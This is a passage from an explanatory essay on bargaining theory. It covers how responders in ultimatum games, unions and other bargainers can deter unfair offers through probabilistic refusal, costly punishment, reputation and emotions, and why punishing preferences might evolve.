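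These refusals cost the proposer just over *d* on average, which cancels his gain. They usually cost the responder less. With $10 to divide and a fair share of $5, she refuses a $4 offer one time in six, which costs her 67 cents on average. She refuses a $1 offer far more often, but loses only 44 cents on average because each refusal costs her just $1. Her average loss is highest for offers of around $3, at about 86 cents.

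### Yudkowsky's acceptance rule

Yudkowsky proposes an acceptance rule, which gives the probability of accepting each possible offer, for a responder who regards $5 out of $10 as fair. She always accepts $5 or more. She accepts a lower offer of $*q* with probability

(5 / (10 − *q*)) to the power 1.01

If the power were 1, the proposer would get exactly $5 on average from any offer below $5, so he would have no reason to prefer a fair offer. With the slightly higher power, the responder refuses a little more often, so unfair offers earn the proposer less than $5 on average, and the lower the offer, the less he earns.

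If the proposer offers $4, for example, the responder accepts about 83% of the time, so he averages $4.99 and she averages $3.33. If he offers $1, she accepts about 55% of the time, so he averages $4.97 and she averages 55 cents.

The proposer loses only a cent or so by offering $4, so he might be tempted to if he slightly overestimates her chance of accepting. If he puts it at 85%, he expects $5.10. She could leave more room for error by using a higher power. With a power of 2, she would accept $4 only 69% of the time, which would give him $4.17 on average but her only $2.78. She would have to reject $4 more often to deter a proposer who enjoys the gamble, as Rotemberg supposes some do, and less often to deter one who dislikes risk.

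Yudkowsky states the rule informally and does not derive it from a decision theory. The rule takes the fair share as given and only sets how often to refuse lower offers.

### Why not refuse every unfair offer?

A responder who refuses everything below $5 also gets an offer of $5 from a proposer who knows her policy. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about using Yudkowsky's rule at work, objected that refusing at random can't make a rational proposer offer more than a fixed threshold would, and that it lets an optimistic proposer convince himself a low offer is worth a try.

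If threats always worked, there would be no single right amount of destruction to threaten. Schelling observes that a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so the threatener loses nothing by making it excessive, whereas someone whose excessive promise works has to deliver all of it.

But unfair offers sometimes arrive anyway, and then the responder's policy lowers her own expected payoff. Yudkowsky considers two players whose estimates of the fair share differ by a cent. If the responder refuses everything below $5, an offer of $4.99 leaves them both with nothing. Under his rule, she accepts it 99.8% of the time. In a passage from a novel, quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky adds that a low offer could be an honest mistake, and that refusing is meant to remove the incentive to be unfair, not to retaliate.

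The responder can also be mistaken. Suppose there is $10 to divide, but she believes there is $12. When the proposer offers a fair $5, she thinks the offer is $1 short and that he is keeping $7 instead of $6. She turns down his fair offer one time in seven if she refuses just often enough to deter this, and every time if she refuses all offers that look unfair.

Schelling works out how the risk of failure affects the best size of a threat. A threat can fail for the same reasons as other commitments, or because the other side wants something different from what the threatener supposed. In the minigame, let *P* be the probability that the proposer makes a greedy offer whatever the responder threatens, and suppose that the threat deters him otherwise. If she refuses every greedy offer, she gets

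2(1 − *P*)

on average. If she refuses only just over a third of them, she gets about

2(1 − *P*) + 2*P*/3

If she made no threat, she would receive a greedy offer, accept it and get 1. Refusing every greedy offer therefore leaves her better off than making no threat only if *P* is below 1/2, but the milder policy does so as long as *P* is below about 3/4.

This calculation assumes that making a threat larger does not make it more likely to work. Schelling compares the assumption to dividing burglars into those who steal for money, whom a moderate chance of punishment deters, and those who steal for fun, whom nothing deters. If burglars' motives vary more gradually, each increase in the chance of punishment deters a few more of them. If proposers vary in the same way, a responder may do better by refusing unfair offers more often than is needed to deter a typical proposer.

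A larger threat can also do more damage by accident. In Schelling's example, a watchdog that bites trespassers more readily is also more likely to bite innocent visitors. Similarly, a responder who refuses too readily may punish people who treated her fairly.

An acceptance rule can have this fault built in. Another commenter on the essay asks why the responder shouldn't demand nearly everything, for instance by accepting each offer with a probability equal to the square of her share. A proposer who knew this rule would do best by offering her two thirds of the $10. But she would accept that offer only four times in nine and average $2.96, less than the $5 she could get by always accepting a fair offer.

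### Dividing a threat

A responder in the ultimatum game must accept or refuse the whole offer, so the only way to make refusal milder is to refuse with some probability. Schelling treats chance as a way to scale down threats that are too large. For example, someone who has a grenade but would rather have tear gas can threaten a small chance of setting the grenade off. In Schelling's model, a one-in-ten chance of a punishment deters as well as a certain punishment a tenth as bad.

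Other punishments can already be divided into smaller amounts. A country that gives foreign aid may threaten to stop it if the recipient misuses the money, but stopping it would hurt both so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. Schelling suggests cutting the aid slightly for each small misuse instead. The recipient is more likely to believe a threat of small cuts, and the first few show that more will follow.

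He recommends this approach particularly when the offence is a matter of degree. It can be hard to name the point at which the offence becomes intolerable, and harder to convince anyone that the full punishment will begin there. A responder who refuses everything below $5 has chosen such a point. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the chance of refusal instead rises steadily from zero as the offer falls.

Schelling argues that a threat left to chance works only if the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. If a responder says only that she may refuse, the proposer can reply that she will still be free to accept, and that accepting will pay her more. Similarly, a man in a rowing boat who says "row, or I'll drown us both" is hard to believe. If he starts rocking the boat, there is a real danger that it will tip over, whether or not he wants it to.

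Schelling imagines a more precise version for two hostile countries. One of them sets up a box containing a roulette wheel, which spins once a day and starts a war if a certain number comes up. Nobody can stop it until the other country gives in. The daily chance of war has to be small, because the danger begins at once and the other country needs time to comply. A responder who refuses at random doesn't have this problem, since the proposer runs no risk until he makes a low offer.

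She does need something like the box, though. She could roll a die to choose her answer, but if it comes up "refuse", she can ignore it and take the money. She must be bound both to the odds and to the result. A program that makes the choice and sends the answer would bind her to both.

In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes relying on a die alone. Before a performance review, he told his boss the odds that he would stay at the company: 100% if he got the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss didn't watch the roll and had only his word that a bad roll would have made him leave. He worked in financial risk analysis, where people are used to thinking in probabilities, and a commenter warned that colleagues elsewhere might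 see such a scheme as a nasty trick and stop trusting him.

### Paying to reduce the proposer's gain

Some games let the responder accept an offer and then pay to take money away from the proposer. If the offer was *d* below the responder's fair share, taking slightly more than *d* from the proposer leaves him worse off than if he had been fair. Unlike the chance of refusal needed to deter a low offer, this amount doesn't depend on the size of the fair share.

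Suppose the responder must pay a third of a dollar to remove a dollar from the proposer, a common price in punishment experiments. If he offers her $4 out of $10, she can remove slightly more than $1 from him for about 33 cents, which leaves her with $3.67 and him with just under $5. Rejecting such offers one time in six would also deter him, but it would cost her twice as much on average.

| Offer out of $10 | Least chance of refusal that deters | Average cost to her of refusing that often | Cost to her of paying to punish |
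|---|---|---|---|
| $4.90 | 2% | 10 cents | 3 cents |
| $4 | 17% | 67 cents | 33 cents |
| $3 | 29% | 86 cents | 67 cents |
| $2 | 38% | 75 cents | $1.00 |
| $1 | 44% | 44 cents | $1.33 |

For the same loss to the proposer, paying to punish costs the responder less than refusing when the offer is above $2.50, and more when it is below. Refusing destroys both players' shares, so what she gives up for each dollar he loses depends on the split. She gives up 67 cents per dollar at an offer of $4, but only 11 cents at $1. After a $1 offer, paying would also cost more than the dollar she received, so she would need money of her own.

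As with refusing, a responder who cares only about money would need to commit herself beforehand to spend the 33 cents.

### Punishment that is too mild

If the punishment is slightly smaller than the minimum, the responder pays for it and still receives unfair offers. *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency* (Rabin, 1997) illustrates this with the Sabotage Game. The proposer can split $20 equally or keep $18 and give the responder $2. The responder can't refuse, but she can spend 10 cents to take $3 from him.

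Rabin expects many responders to sabotage the proposer after an unfair offer. Even so, the proposer ends up with $15, more than the $10 he would get by being fair. If he cares mainly about money, he makes the unfair offer and accepts the sabotage. The responder gets $1.90, and $3.10 of the original $20 disappears. To deter him, she would have to be able to destroy more than $8 of his money. At the same price this would cost her about 27 cents, but she would never have to spend it because he would make the fair offer.

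Rabin compares this to an employer who pays unfair wages and accepts some retaliation from the workers because fair wages would cost even more. The waste occurs even though both sides can predict exactly what will happen.

In the ultimatum game, the only available punishment takes everything from the proposer, so he won't make an offer that he knows the responder will refuse. Rabin contrasts this with a "Squishy Game", in which the responder can't change the proposed split but can shrink the whole sum by any fraction. Shrinking it by slightly more than *d*/(1 − *s* + *d*) is enough to deter him, and this fraction equals the least chance of refusal needed to deter him. A responder who can commit to that amount no longer needs to randomise. But if she decides after the offer, out of resentment, she may destroy less than is needed to deter him.

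In *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2005) tested a game of this kind on students. The proposer offered the responder the same number of cents from each of ten 25-cent coins. In the ordinary version, the responder could accept or refuse the division of the whole $2.50. In the other, she chose how many coins to divide, and both players lost the rest. Twenty-four proposers and 24 responders played each version for 20 rounds with changing partners.

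When responders could shrink the sum, the number of nearly equal offers, 12 or 13 cents per coin, rose from 131 to 160 out of 480. But the number of offers of 7 cents or less also rose, from 60 to 102. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that low offers had become less risky because responders often shrank the sum instead of destroying all of it.

On average, these responders destroyed enough to make unfair offers less profitable than equal ones. After an offer of 6 or 7 cents, they destroyed 46% of the sum, while about a third would have cancelled the proposer's gain over an equal split. Their choices imply that a proposer earned about $1.00 from such an offer, compared with $1.13 from a nearly equal one. In the ordinary game, the figures were about 19 cents and $1.23, although only ten of the offers there were for 6 or 7 cents. Unfair offers therefore reduced a proposer's earnings in both games,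 but by much less when responders could shrink the sum.

Punishment that grows with the offence may work better in some populations than in others. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) simulates players who contribute to a common fund in groups of four and can pay to punish low contributors. Graduated punishment falls steadily as a player contributes more, while strict punishment stays almost constant until the contribution nears a threshold, then drops sharply. Graduated punishment produced more cooperation when players met at random, and strict punishment produced more when they kept meeting the same neighbours.

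Under graduated punishment, even a player far below the threshold benefits from contributing a little more. But the simulations are only loosely related to deterrence in bargaining, because the players don't foresee punishment or change their behaviour to avoid it. Low scorers are more likely to die and be replaced by a survivor's offspring, so a player can gain by harming its neighbours even if the punishment never deters anyone.

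### When some responders are lenient

A responder may have to refuse more often than the minimum if the proposer can't tell her apart from more lenient people. In an example of Yudkowsky's, most responders accept $3 out of $10 with probability 70%. This gives the proposer $4.90 on average, so if everyone did the same, he would do better to offer $5. But suppose that some responders accept $3 with probability 90%, which gives him $6.30. If *f* is the fraction of lenient responders, he averages

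4.90 + 1.40*f*

by offering $3. This is more than $5 once *f* is above 1/14. He then offers $3 to everyone, including the people whose own refusals would have been enough to deter him.

If some responders are lenient, the others can restore the deterrent by refusing more often. If a fifth are lenient, the rest must accept a $3 offer less than 67% of the time. If half are lenient, the rest must accept it less than 53% of the time. If more than about 79% are lenient, the proposer gains by offering $3 even if everyone else always refuses.

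The lenient responders benefit when the others deter unfair offers, because everybody then gets $5. They also lose less when a $3 offer does arrive, averaging $2.70, compared with $2.10 for someone who accepts 70% of the time. Shimao and Nakamaru describe the same difficulty in groups that punish low contributors, where people who leave the punishing to others often do better than those who punish. If responders copy whoever earns the most, leniency could spread until unfair offers become profitable.

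Yudkowsky suggests that lenient responders may explain why people in experiments refuse low offers more often than his rule requires. The extra refusals would make sense if proposers hope to meet someone lenient, but they would be wasteful if a proposer knew whom he was facing, because he could make low offers only to people likely to accept them.

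## When does punishment pay through later rounds of bargaining?

When the same people bargain repeatedly, a responder can gain from refusing a poor offer because the refusal leads to better offers later. Unlike a frustrated responder in a single game, she doesn't have to want the proposer to suffer. Causal decision theory also recommends refusing here, because the refusal causes the better offers.

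Suppose a proposer and a responder divide $10 in every round, with no known end, and the proposer can offer only $5 or $2. A dollar that the responder will receive next round is worth δ dollars to her now. Her discount factor, δ, is between 0 and 1, and is lower if she is impatient or if the bargaining may stop at any time.

If she accepts $2 in every round, her payments are worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). If she refuses once and then receives $5 in every later round, she gets nothing now and later payments worth 5δ/(1 − δ). Refusing is better when 5δ > 2, or δ > 2/5. At a δ of 0.9, refusing is worth $45 and accepting is worth $20.

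This calculation assumes that the proposer responds to the refusal by offering more. If he does so only with probability *p*, and she otherwise goes back to accepting $2, δ must exceed 2/(2 + 3*p*). This threshold is 0.57 if *p* is a half and 0.87 if *p* is a tenth. If he never responds, she loses $2 by refusing and gains nothing. If she has to refuse ten times before he offers $5, δ must exceed 0.91.

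He has a reason to respond if he uses her past answers to predict her future ones. Suppose he offers $5 until she accepts $2, and offers $2 ever after. If he offers $2 before she has ever accepted it, she faces the choice just described, and she refuses if δ is above 2/5. Since he expects that, he does best to offer $5. These policies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so her threat to refuse is credible without a contract or a taste for revenge. But in another subgame-perfect equilibrium, he offers $2 whatever she has done before, and she always accepts.

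### A known last round

Now suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, a refusal can't improve any later offer, so a responder who cares only about money accepts $2. The proposer therefore offers $2 in the tenth round whatever has happened before. Since a refusal in the ninth round can't improve the tenth offer, she accepts $2 in the ninth round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and would still apply if there were a thousand rounds.

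Selten published this argument in 1978 as the chain-store paradox. A chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another. By backward induction, the store accommodates every competitor, including the first. This is a paradox because, with many towns still to come, it looks sensible to start a ruinous price war against the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a store that cares only about profit can gain by acting like one that always fights, as long as the other players think there is a small chance that it really is that kind of store.

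Their reasoning also applies to offers of $5 and $2. Suppose that twenty proposers meet the same responder in turn, and each sees how she answered the earlier ones. The proposers think there is a 1% chance that she is a committed punisher, who always refuses $2. If she is not one, she cares only about money and values all rounds equally. As in a single game, a chance of refusal above 3/8 deters a proposer from offering $2.

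In the last round only a committed punisher refuses $2, so the proposer offers $5 only if he thinks there is at least a 3/8 chance that the responder is committed. With two rounds left, a smaller chance is enough to deter him from offering $2, because an ordinary responder also has a reason to refuse. If she accepted, she would show that she isn't committed, and the last proposer would offer her $2. In equilibrium, the chance needed with *n* rounds left is (3/8)ⁿ. That is about 14% with two rounds left and 0.7% with five, which is below the 1% that these proposers start with.

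The first sixteen proposers therefore offer $5. The seventeenth offers $2, because with four rounds left only a suspicion of about 2% or more would deter him. The responder refuses him about 19% of the time, and a refusal raises the next proposer's suspicion to about 5%. An ordinary responder expects $88 over the twenty rounds, compared with $40 if the proposers were certain that she cared only about money.

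Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, apply this idea to unions, which may strike over a poor offer so that the employer bargains less hard next time. They know of only one formal model of such strikes, by Calabuig and Olcina (2000). In it, a tough union strikes unless it gets everything above the least profit the firm would accept. A firm that doesn't know which kind of union it faces makes a low offer to find out, and ordinary unions may strike several times to pass as tough. There are more strikes when the players are more patient.

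Chun and colleagues find this model unsatisfying because all the strikes come early, before the union has established a lasting reputation for toughness, whereas real strikes tend to recur. They prefer the economist John Hicks's suggestion that unions strike from time to time to keep employers aware of their power. As far as they know, nobody has yet built a model of this.

A fight can also change later bargaining by permanently weakening one side. In a model by Chun and colleagues, the union and the firm both spend money in every round to prepare for a possible strike. A union that loses a strike dissolves, which ends this spending for both sides. Suppose each side spends 1 per round and the union wins half of all strikes. If the discount factor δ is 0.5, they fight when a strike costs each side less than 0.5. If δ is 0.9, they fight when it costs each less than 4.5, so caring more about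 the future makes a strike more likely.

### When both sides may be obstinate

In the twenty-round example, only the responder could be a committed punisher. Such a reputation is very valuable when the other side can't have one. Myerson showed in a 1991 textbook that if one bargainer may be committed to insisting on a certain share, and the two can make offers often enough, she gets almost all of that share with almost no delay. This holds however small the chance that she is actually committed.

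In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model two players bargaining over a pie that loses value to them as time passes. Each player is obstinate with some probability. An obstinate player always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that good and refuses the rest. An ordinary player can imitate an obstinate one by sticking to the same demand. When offers are frequent, an ordinary player who stops imitating can do no better than accept the other's demand, so each waits in the hope that the other will give in first.

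Each ordinary player gives in at random, at a rate that makes the other just willing to keep waiting. For the first player this rate is

λ₁ = *r*₂(1 − α₁) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1)

where α₁ and α₂ are the two demands, as shares of the pie, and *r*₂ is the rate at which the pie loses value for the second player. The top of the fraction is what he loses per unit of time by not accepting her offer of 1 − α₁. The bottom is what he gains if she gives in. His own rate λ₂ has the same form with the players exchanged.

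The longer a player holds out, the more likely it seems that he or she is obstinate. The two players must become certain of each other's obstinacy at the same moment. If he became certain about her first, he would give in at once unless he were obstinate too. She would foresee this and would not give in just beforehand, so he would have had no reason to wait.

If nobody gave in at the start, the first player would look certain to be obstinate after a time

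*T*₁ = −ln(*z*₁) / λ₁

where *z*₁ is the probability that she is obstinate. The player with the larger *T* is the weaker one, and has to give in immediately with some probability. If that player doesn't, the other's suspicion jumps by just enough for the two reputations to reach certainty together.

For example, suppose each player demands 60% and the pie loses value at 5% a month for both. Each λ is 0.05 × 0.4/0.2, or 10% a month. If she is obstinate with probability 10% and he with probability 1%, her *T* is 23 months and his is 46. He gives in at once with probability 90%. If they are ordinary players, she expects 58% of the pie and he expects 40%.

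If each side has a 1% chance of being obstinate, neither gives in at the start. They take about five months on average to agree, and an ordinary player on either side expects a payoff worth only 40% of the pie, so a fifth of the pie's value is lost. Each would have been better off agreeing at once on an even split.

Demanding more can weaken a player's position. If she raises her demand to 80% while he stays at 60%, and each is obstinate with probability 1%, her *T* is 184 months and his is 92. She is now the one who gives in at once with probability 90%. He would get only 20% by accepting her demand, so he loses little by waiting, and even a small chance that she will give in keeps him waiting. An ordinary player in her position therefore gives in slowly, so her holding out is only weak evidence that she is obstinate.

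Players can choose which obstinate type to imitate. Abreu and Gul show that if there are many types to choose from, the delay disappears as the probability that each player is obstinate goes to zero. The split then depends on the players' relative patience. The first player's share approaches *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the players' discount rates, so a player whose discount rate is half the other's gets two thirds.

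These results assume obstinate players who never compromise. Abreu and Gul note that their analysis may fail if some players demand a certain share but would accept 80% of it. An ordinary player could then stop pretending to be obstinate without accepting the opponent's full demand.

### Strikes between offers

Some bargainers can do more than wait after a refusal. Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, study a union and a firm that take turns proposing a new wage. After each refusal, the union decides whether to strike, which leaves both sides with nothing for that period, or keep working at the old wage. Both sides know each other's preferences and the firm's profits.

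*Wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time under exogenous strike decisions* (Ozkardas and Rusinowska, 2012) distinguishes three policies the union might be bound to follow. Suppose there are 100 units to divide each period, the old wage is 40, both sides have a δ of 0.9, and the union makes the first offer.

| When the union strikes | Wage they agree on at once |
|---|---|
| Never | 40 |
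| After every refusal | 52.6 |
| Only after the firm refuses its offer | 71.6 |

The last policy gives the union the most because the firm faces a strike when it refuses the union's offers, while the union can refuse the firm's offers and keep earning 40. If the old wage is a fraction *w* of the total, the wage under this policy is (1 + δ*w*)/(1 + δ).

A union that isn't bound to strike still needs a reason to give up its 40 units when the firm refuses. In equilibrium, it strikes because its choice changes what the firm expects. If the union keeps working, the firm expects no future strikes and the wage stays at 40. If the union strikes, the firm expects more strikes after further refusals and offers 68.4 in the next period. The union's discounted average payoff over all periods is 61.6 if it strikes and 40 if it keeps working.

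In general, the threat is credible if *w* is at most δ². With an old wage of 40, it is credible if δ is at least about 0.63. A less patient union would give up too much now for a wage increase that starts only next period.

Never striking is also an equilibrium. If the firm ignores strikes when deciding what to offer, the union gains nothing by calling one. Because one equilibrium is good for the union and the other is bad, the players can punish each other by switching between them, and this makes further outcomes possible. With the numbers above, the union can strike for three periods before the two sides agree on a wage of 58. Both would prefer to agree on 58 immediately. But if the union settles early or stops striking, the firm takes it to be weak and the wage falls to 40. If the firm makes a serious offer early, the union holds out for the highest wage.

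Fernandez and Glazer show that fully rational and informed players may strike for several periods before agreeing. Their account of the highest wage needed correction for cases where the two sides differ in patience. According to Ozkardas and Rusinowska, Bolt showed in 1995 that striking only after the firm refuses an offer supports that wage only if the union is no more patient than the firm. A more patient union needs a modified pattern of strikes. Houba and Wen derive the exact limits on what each side can get in every case in *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (2007).

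### Destroying part of the pie

A strike destroys one period's income and leaves later income intact. In *Strategic Bargaining with Destructive Power*, Manzini considers a union and a firm dividing a single sum, part of which the union can permanently destroy whenever the firm refuses its offer. In one equilibrium the union never destroys anything, and with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 it gets 52.6% of the sum by making the first offer. In another, the union would destroy a fixed fraction of what remains each time the firm refused its offer, so the firm accepts a worse deal at once.

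The table shows the second equilibrium for different fractions, again with δ = 0.9. The last two columns compare the union's choices if the firm unexpectedly refuses. They give what the union would receive in the next round, as a percentage of the original pie.

| Fraction destroyed after a refusal | Union's share if the firm accepts at once | Next round if the union destroys | Next round if it doesn't |
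|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| 10% | 70% | 57% | 47% |
| 30% | 85% | 54% | 47% |
| 50% | 92% | 42% | 47% |

Destroying 10% is credible because the union gets a larger share of the smaller pie. If it once left the pie whole, the firm would expect it to do so from then on and would offer the smaller share that a union gets when it never destroys anything. Destroying half isn't credible, because the larger share doesn't make up for the loss. The most the union can credibly destroy each time is about 42%, which gives it 90% of the pie. This limit depends on patience (δ), and no amount of destruction is credible when δ is below about 0.62.

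When the players are very patient, even a little destructive power can get the union a large share. With a δ of 0.999, a union that destroys 1% each time the firm refuses gets 92%. Such patient players lose almost nothing by waiting, so nearly all the loss from a refusal comes from the destruction, which only the firm's refusals trigger.

A threat to punish fails if there is a known last punishment, as in the chain-store paradox. Manzini shows that a union which planned to destroy part of the pie only a certain number of times would have no reason to do so the last time, since it would gain nothing later. The time before would then become the last, and so on back to the first. Destroying a fixed amount each time also fails, because the pie eventually runs out and there is again a last time. Destroying a fraction of what remains always leaves something to destroy later.

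If the players' policies can depend on everything that has happened, the union can also get any share between its shares in the two equilibria, and patient players may delay agreement. In *Bargaining with Surplus Destruction*, Bush, Shi and Wen (1998) also find equilibria with delay and destruction when one player can destroy what the players are dividing. Real delay remains possible even when the time between offers becomes negligible. Manzini notes that a similar range of outcomes is standard in models of "money burning", such as the one in *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining* (Avery and Zemsky, 1994). In these models, a player can make the opponent worse off for refusing without damaging what they are dividing.

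Being able to take a costly action between offers doesn't always create several equilibria. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, give two examples in which the players divide 1 unit each period and play a separate game after every refusal. In one, the first player can take an action that lowers her payoff by 0.2 and raises the second player's by 0.6. He can make up her loss through his next offer and still gain 0.4. If she is expected to take this action whenever he refuses her offer, he gains more by refusing, so she has to offer him more. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, her share falls from 53% to 32%.

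In the other example, the action lowers her payoff by 1.1 and raises his by only 0.9. He can't compensate her without ending up worse off, so she never takes the action, and the only equilibrium is immediate agreement on the usual shares. Small changes to the payoffs don't alter this.

When several equilibria exist, a player can't tell from the theory which one to expect. Chun and colleagues make this objection to Fernandez and Glazer's model, and add that the complicated plans behind its equilibria are hard to justify in real negotiations. A union may strike because it believes the firm will read the strike as a sign of more to come. If the firm doesn't expect more strikes, the union loses a period's wages without gaining anything.

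## Must others be able to see that an agent will punish?

In a single meeting between strangers, a responder can't build a reputation by refusing. Her willingness to punish improves the offer she gets only if the proposer can recognise it in some other way, or at least knows how common it is among people like her.

### Anger as a guarantee

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that emotions can make threats believable without a contract. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), Hirshleifer distinguishes anger and gratitude, which are reactions to what somebody has done, from steadier feelings such as love and hatred. Anger can guarantee a threat because an angry person will carry it out even when doing so leaves them worse off, and gratitude can guarantee a promise in the same way.

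In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank imagines a man who wants to steal a $200 briefcase. To press charges, the owner would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings, so an owner who cares only about money would let the theft go. The thief will take the briefcase if he knows the owner is like this, but not if he can tell that the owner would be outraged enough to go to court anyway.

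Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, makes a similar point about trust. A blush can give away a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but people more readily trust someone they know can't lie without blushing.

An angry look won't deter greedy offers if anyone can fake it. Suppose proposers in the minigame make fair offers to responders who look angry enough to refuse a greedy one. An impostor, who looks angry but would accept, gets 2 if the proposer believes her and 1 if he doesn't. A real punisher gets 2 if the proposer believes her and 0 if he doesn't. Impostors therefore do better and become more common. Once fewer than a third of the angry-looking responders would really refuse, a proposer gains by making greedy offers to all of them.

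Frank replies that emotions work as signals only because they are hard to fake, as Collins explains in a review, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. If people could copy them easily, others would stop paying attention to them and copying would gain nothing. This explains why a reliable signal has to be hard to fake, but not why impostors with better control of their faces never evolved.

### Which preferences spread?

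In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach to studying such questions. Each agent chooses whatever best satisfies its preferences. These choices produce material payoffs, such as money or goods, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common in the next generation. An agent can enjoy revenge for its own sake, but its preference for revenge spreads only if it leads to higher material payoffs.

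In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) offers an evolutionary explanation for why people harm those who harmed them, even though the damage is already done. Mutants with an incentive to retaliate can reproduce more successfully than agents without one.

Suppose some responders in the minigame are punishers, who would rather refuse a greedy offer than accept it, while the other responders and all proposers care only about money. If a proposer can see which kind of responder he faces, he makes fair offers to punishers and greedy offers to the others. If he can't, he makes everyone the same offer, and a greedy offer earns him more than a fair one only if fewer than a third of responders are punishers.

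| What the proposer knows | Punisher gets | Other responders get |
|---|---|---|
| Each responder's preferences | 2 | 1 |
| Only that fewer than a third are punishers | 0 | 1 |
| Only that more than a third are punishers | 2 | 2 |

Punishers take over when others can see their preferences. If preferences are hidden, a rare punisher loses the offers it refuses and gets nothing in return. Even if punishers are already common, hidden preferences let other responders benefit from the fairer offers that punishment encourages, and these responders lose less when a proposer is greedy by mistake. The punishers' share of the population therefore falls slowly until greedy offers become profitable.

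The last case changes if a proposer recognises the responder's preferences with some probability *s*. Suppose that more than a third of responders are punishers. A punisher still always gets 2. A responder who would accept a greedy offer gets 2 if the proposer doesn't recognise her and 1 if the proposer does, which averages 2 − *s*. Punishers therefore have an advantage for any *s* above 0, provided that mistakes are rare enough. It is harder for punishers to spread when they are rare, because they then gain only if proposers recognise them more than half the time.

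Which kind of punishing preference spreads may depend on the other games people play. In *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2007), agents play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which the recipient can't refuse, and they must have the same social preferences in both. They evolve a strong preference for reciprocating fair and unfair treatment but little interest in equal payoffs as such, because a dictator who cared about equality would give money away without getting anything back.

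### What the theorems establish

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved general results about visibility in 2007. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a symmetric game, and they can have any preferences about its outcomes. Material payoffs again determine which preferences spread.

If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give both players a higher material payoff. If players can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. In that case, every strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who switched to another policy would get a lower payoff, is stable.

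These conclusions mostly hold for outcomes without randomising when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium, which is stable when preferences are completely hidden, may stop being stable if there is even a tiny chance of seeing them.

To apply these results to the minigame, we can make it symmetric by tossing a coin to decide who proposes. Each player then averages 2 if everyone makes fair offers, and also if everyone makes and accepts greedy offers, since they get 3 half the time and 1 the other half. Both outcomes are efficient, so the theorem about visible preferences rules out neither. It rules out only outcomes in which some offers are refused.

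The greedy outcome is a strict equilibrium, so it is stable when preferences are hidden. The fair outcome is an equilibrium but not a strict one, because a responder who would accept a greedy offer does equally well if nobody makes one. The theorem neither rules out the fair outcome nor guarantees that it will last.

### Hidden punishers in small groups

These theorems assume a population so large that one member makes no difference to it. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler showed in 1999 that a preference for refusing greedy offers can survive in a small group even when nobody can tell who has it.

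For example, suppose that two people in a group of six are punishers. Everyone both proposes and responds, and knows how many punishers there are but not who they are. If one of the other four proposes, two of his five possible partners would refuse a greedy offer. Being greedy would earn him 1.8 on average, so he makes the fair offer and gets 2. A punisher who proposes has only one other punisher among her five possible partners, so being greedy earns her 2.4 on average. Both kinds of player average 1.6 as responders, so punishers earn more overall.

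In this example a lone punisher still does worse than the others, so punishers can stay established more easily than they can become established. The advantage also depends on the group being small, because leaving one person out of a large group barely changes the odds of meeting a punisher.

*The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* extends the idea to a large population that repeatedly splits into random groups. Players interact anonymously within their group and cannot see each other's preferences. Punishers either take over the population or disappear, while people who prefer to reward kindness survive only alongside selfish ones.

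A simple calculation shows why a population may not settle at a stable mix of punishers and non-punishers. Suppose that responders form random groups of five, and that proposers know how many punishers each group contains. Two punishers are enough to deter greedy offers to the whole group, but one isn't. A responder gains 1 by being a punisher if exactly one of the other four is a punisher too, because she then secures fair offers for the group. If none of the others is, she loses 1. If two or more are, it makes no difference. On average, she gains if punishers make up more than a fifth of the population and loses if they make up less, so their share grows if it starts above a fifth and shrinks if it starts below.

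So a proposer doesn't need to know what an individual responder is like. He can respond to the make-up of her group, and she benefits if her own preference noticeably affects that make-up.

### Evolutionary models of the ultimatum game

Other models skip preferences and let policies evolve directly. They usually describe a responder by her minimum acceptable offer, below which she refuses everything.

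Gale and colleagues' model of learning, described earlier, is of this kind, and so is a model by David Rand and colleagues (2013). In the latter, 100 individuals each have an offer and a minimum, both between 0 and 1, and everyone plays everyone else in both roles. Those who earn more are more likely to reproduce. Occasionally a newcomer gets a random offer and minimum instead of inheriting them. When earnings have only a weak effect on reproduction, average offers and minimums rise towards the levels seen in experiments.

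Nobody gains by refusing in either model, but refusals persist in both because mistakes cost responders less than they cost proposers. For example, when 10 euros are being divided, a responder who refuses an offer of 1 euro loses only that euro, while the proposer loses the 8 euros they would have kept by offering 2, if the responder would have accepted 2.

In a model by Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund (2000), a proposer makes his usual offer unless he knows that the responder has accepted less before, in which case he offers less. Proposers also occasionally try a slightly lower offer, which reveals which responders will accept it. A responder with a low minimum loses less by refusing offers, but she may get worse offers later, and this disadvantage allows fair offers to evolve.

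### Biased mutation

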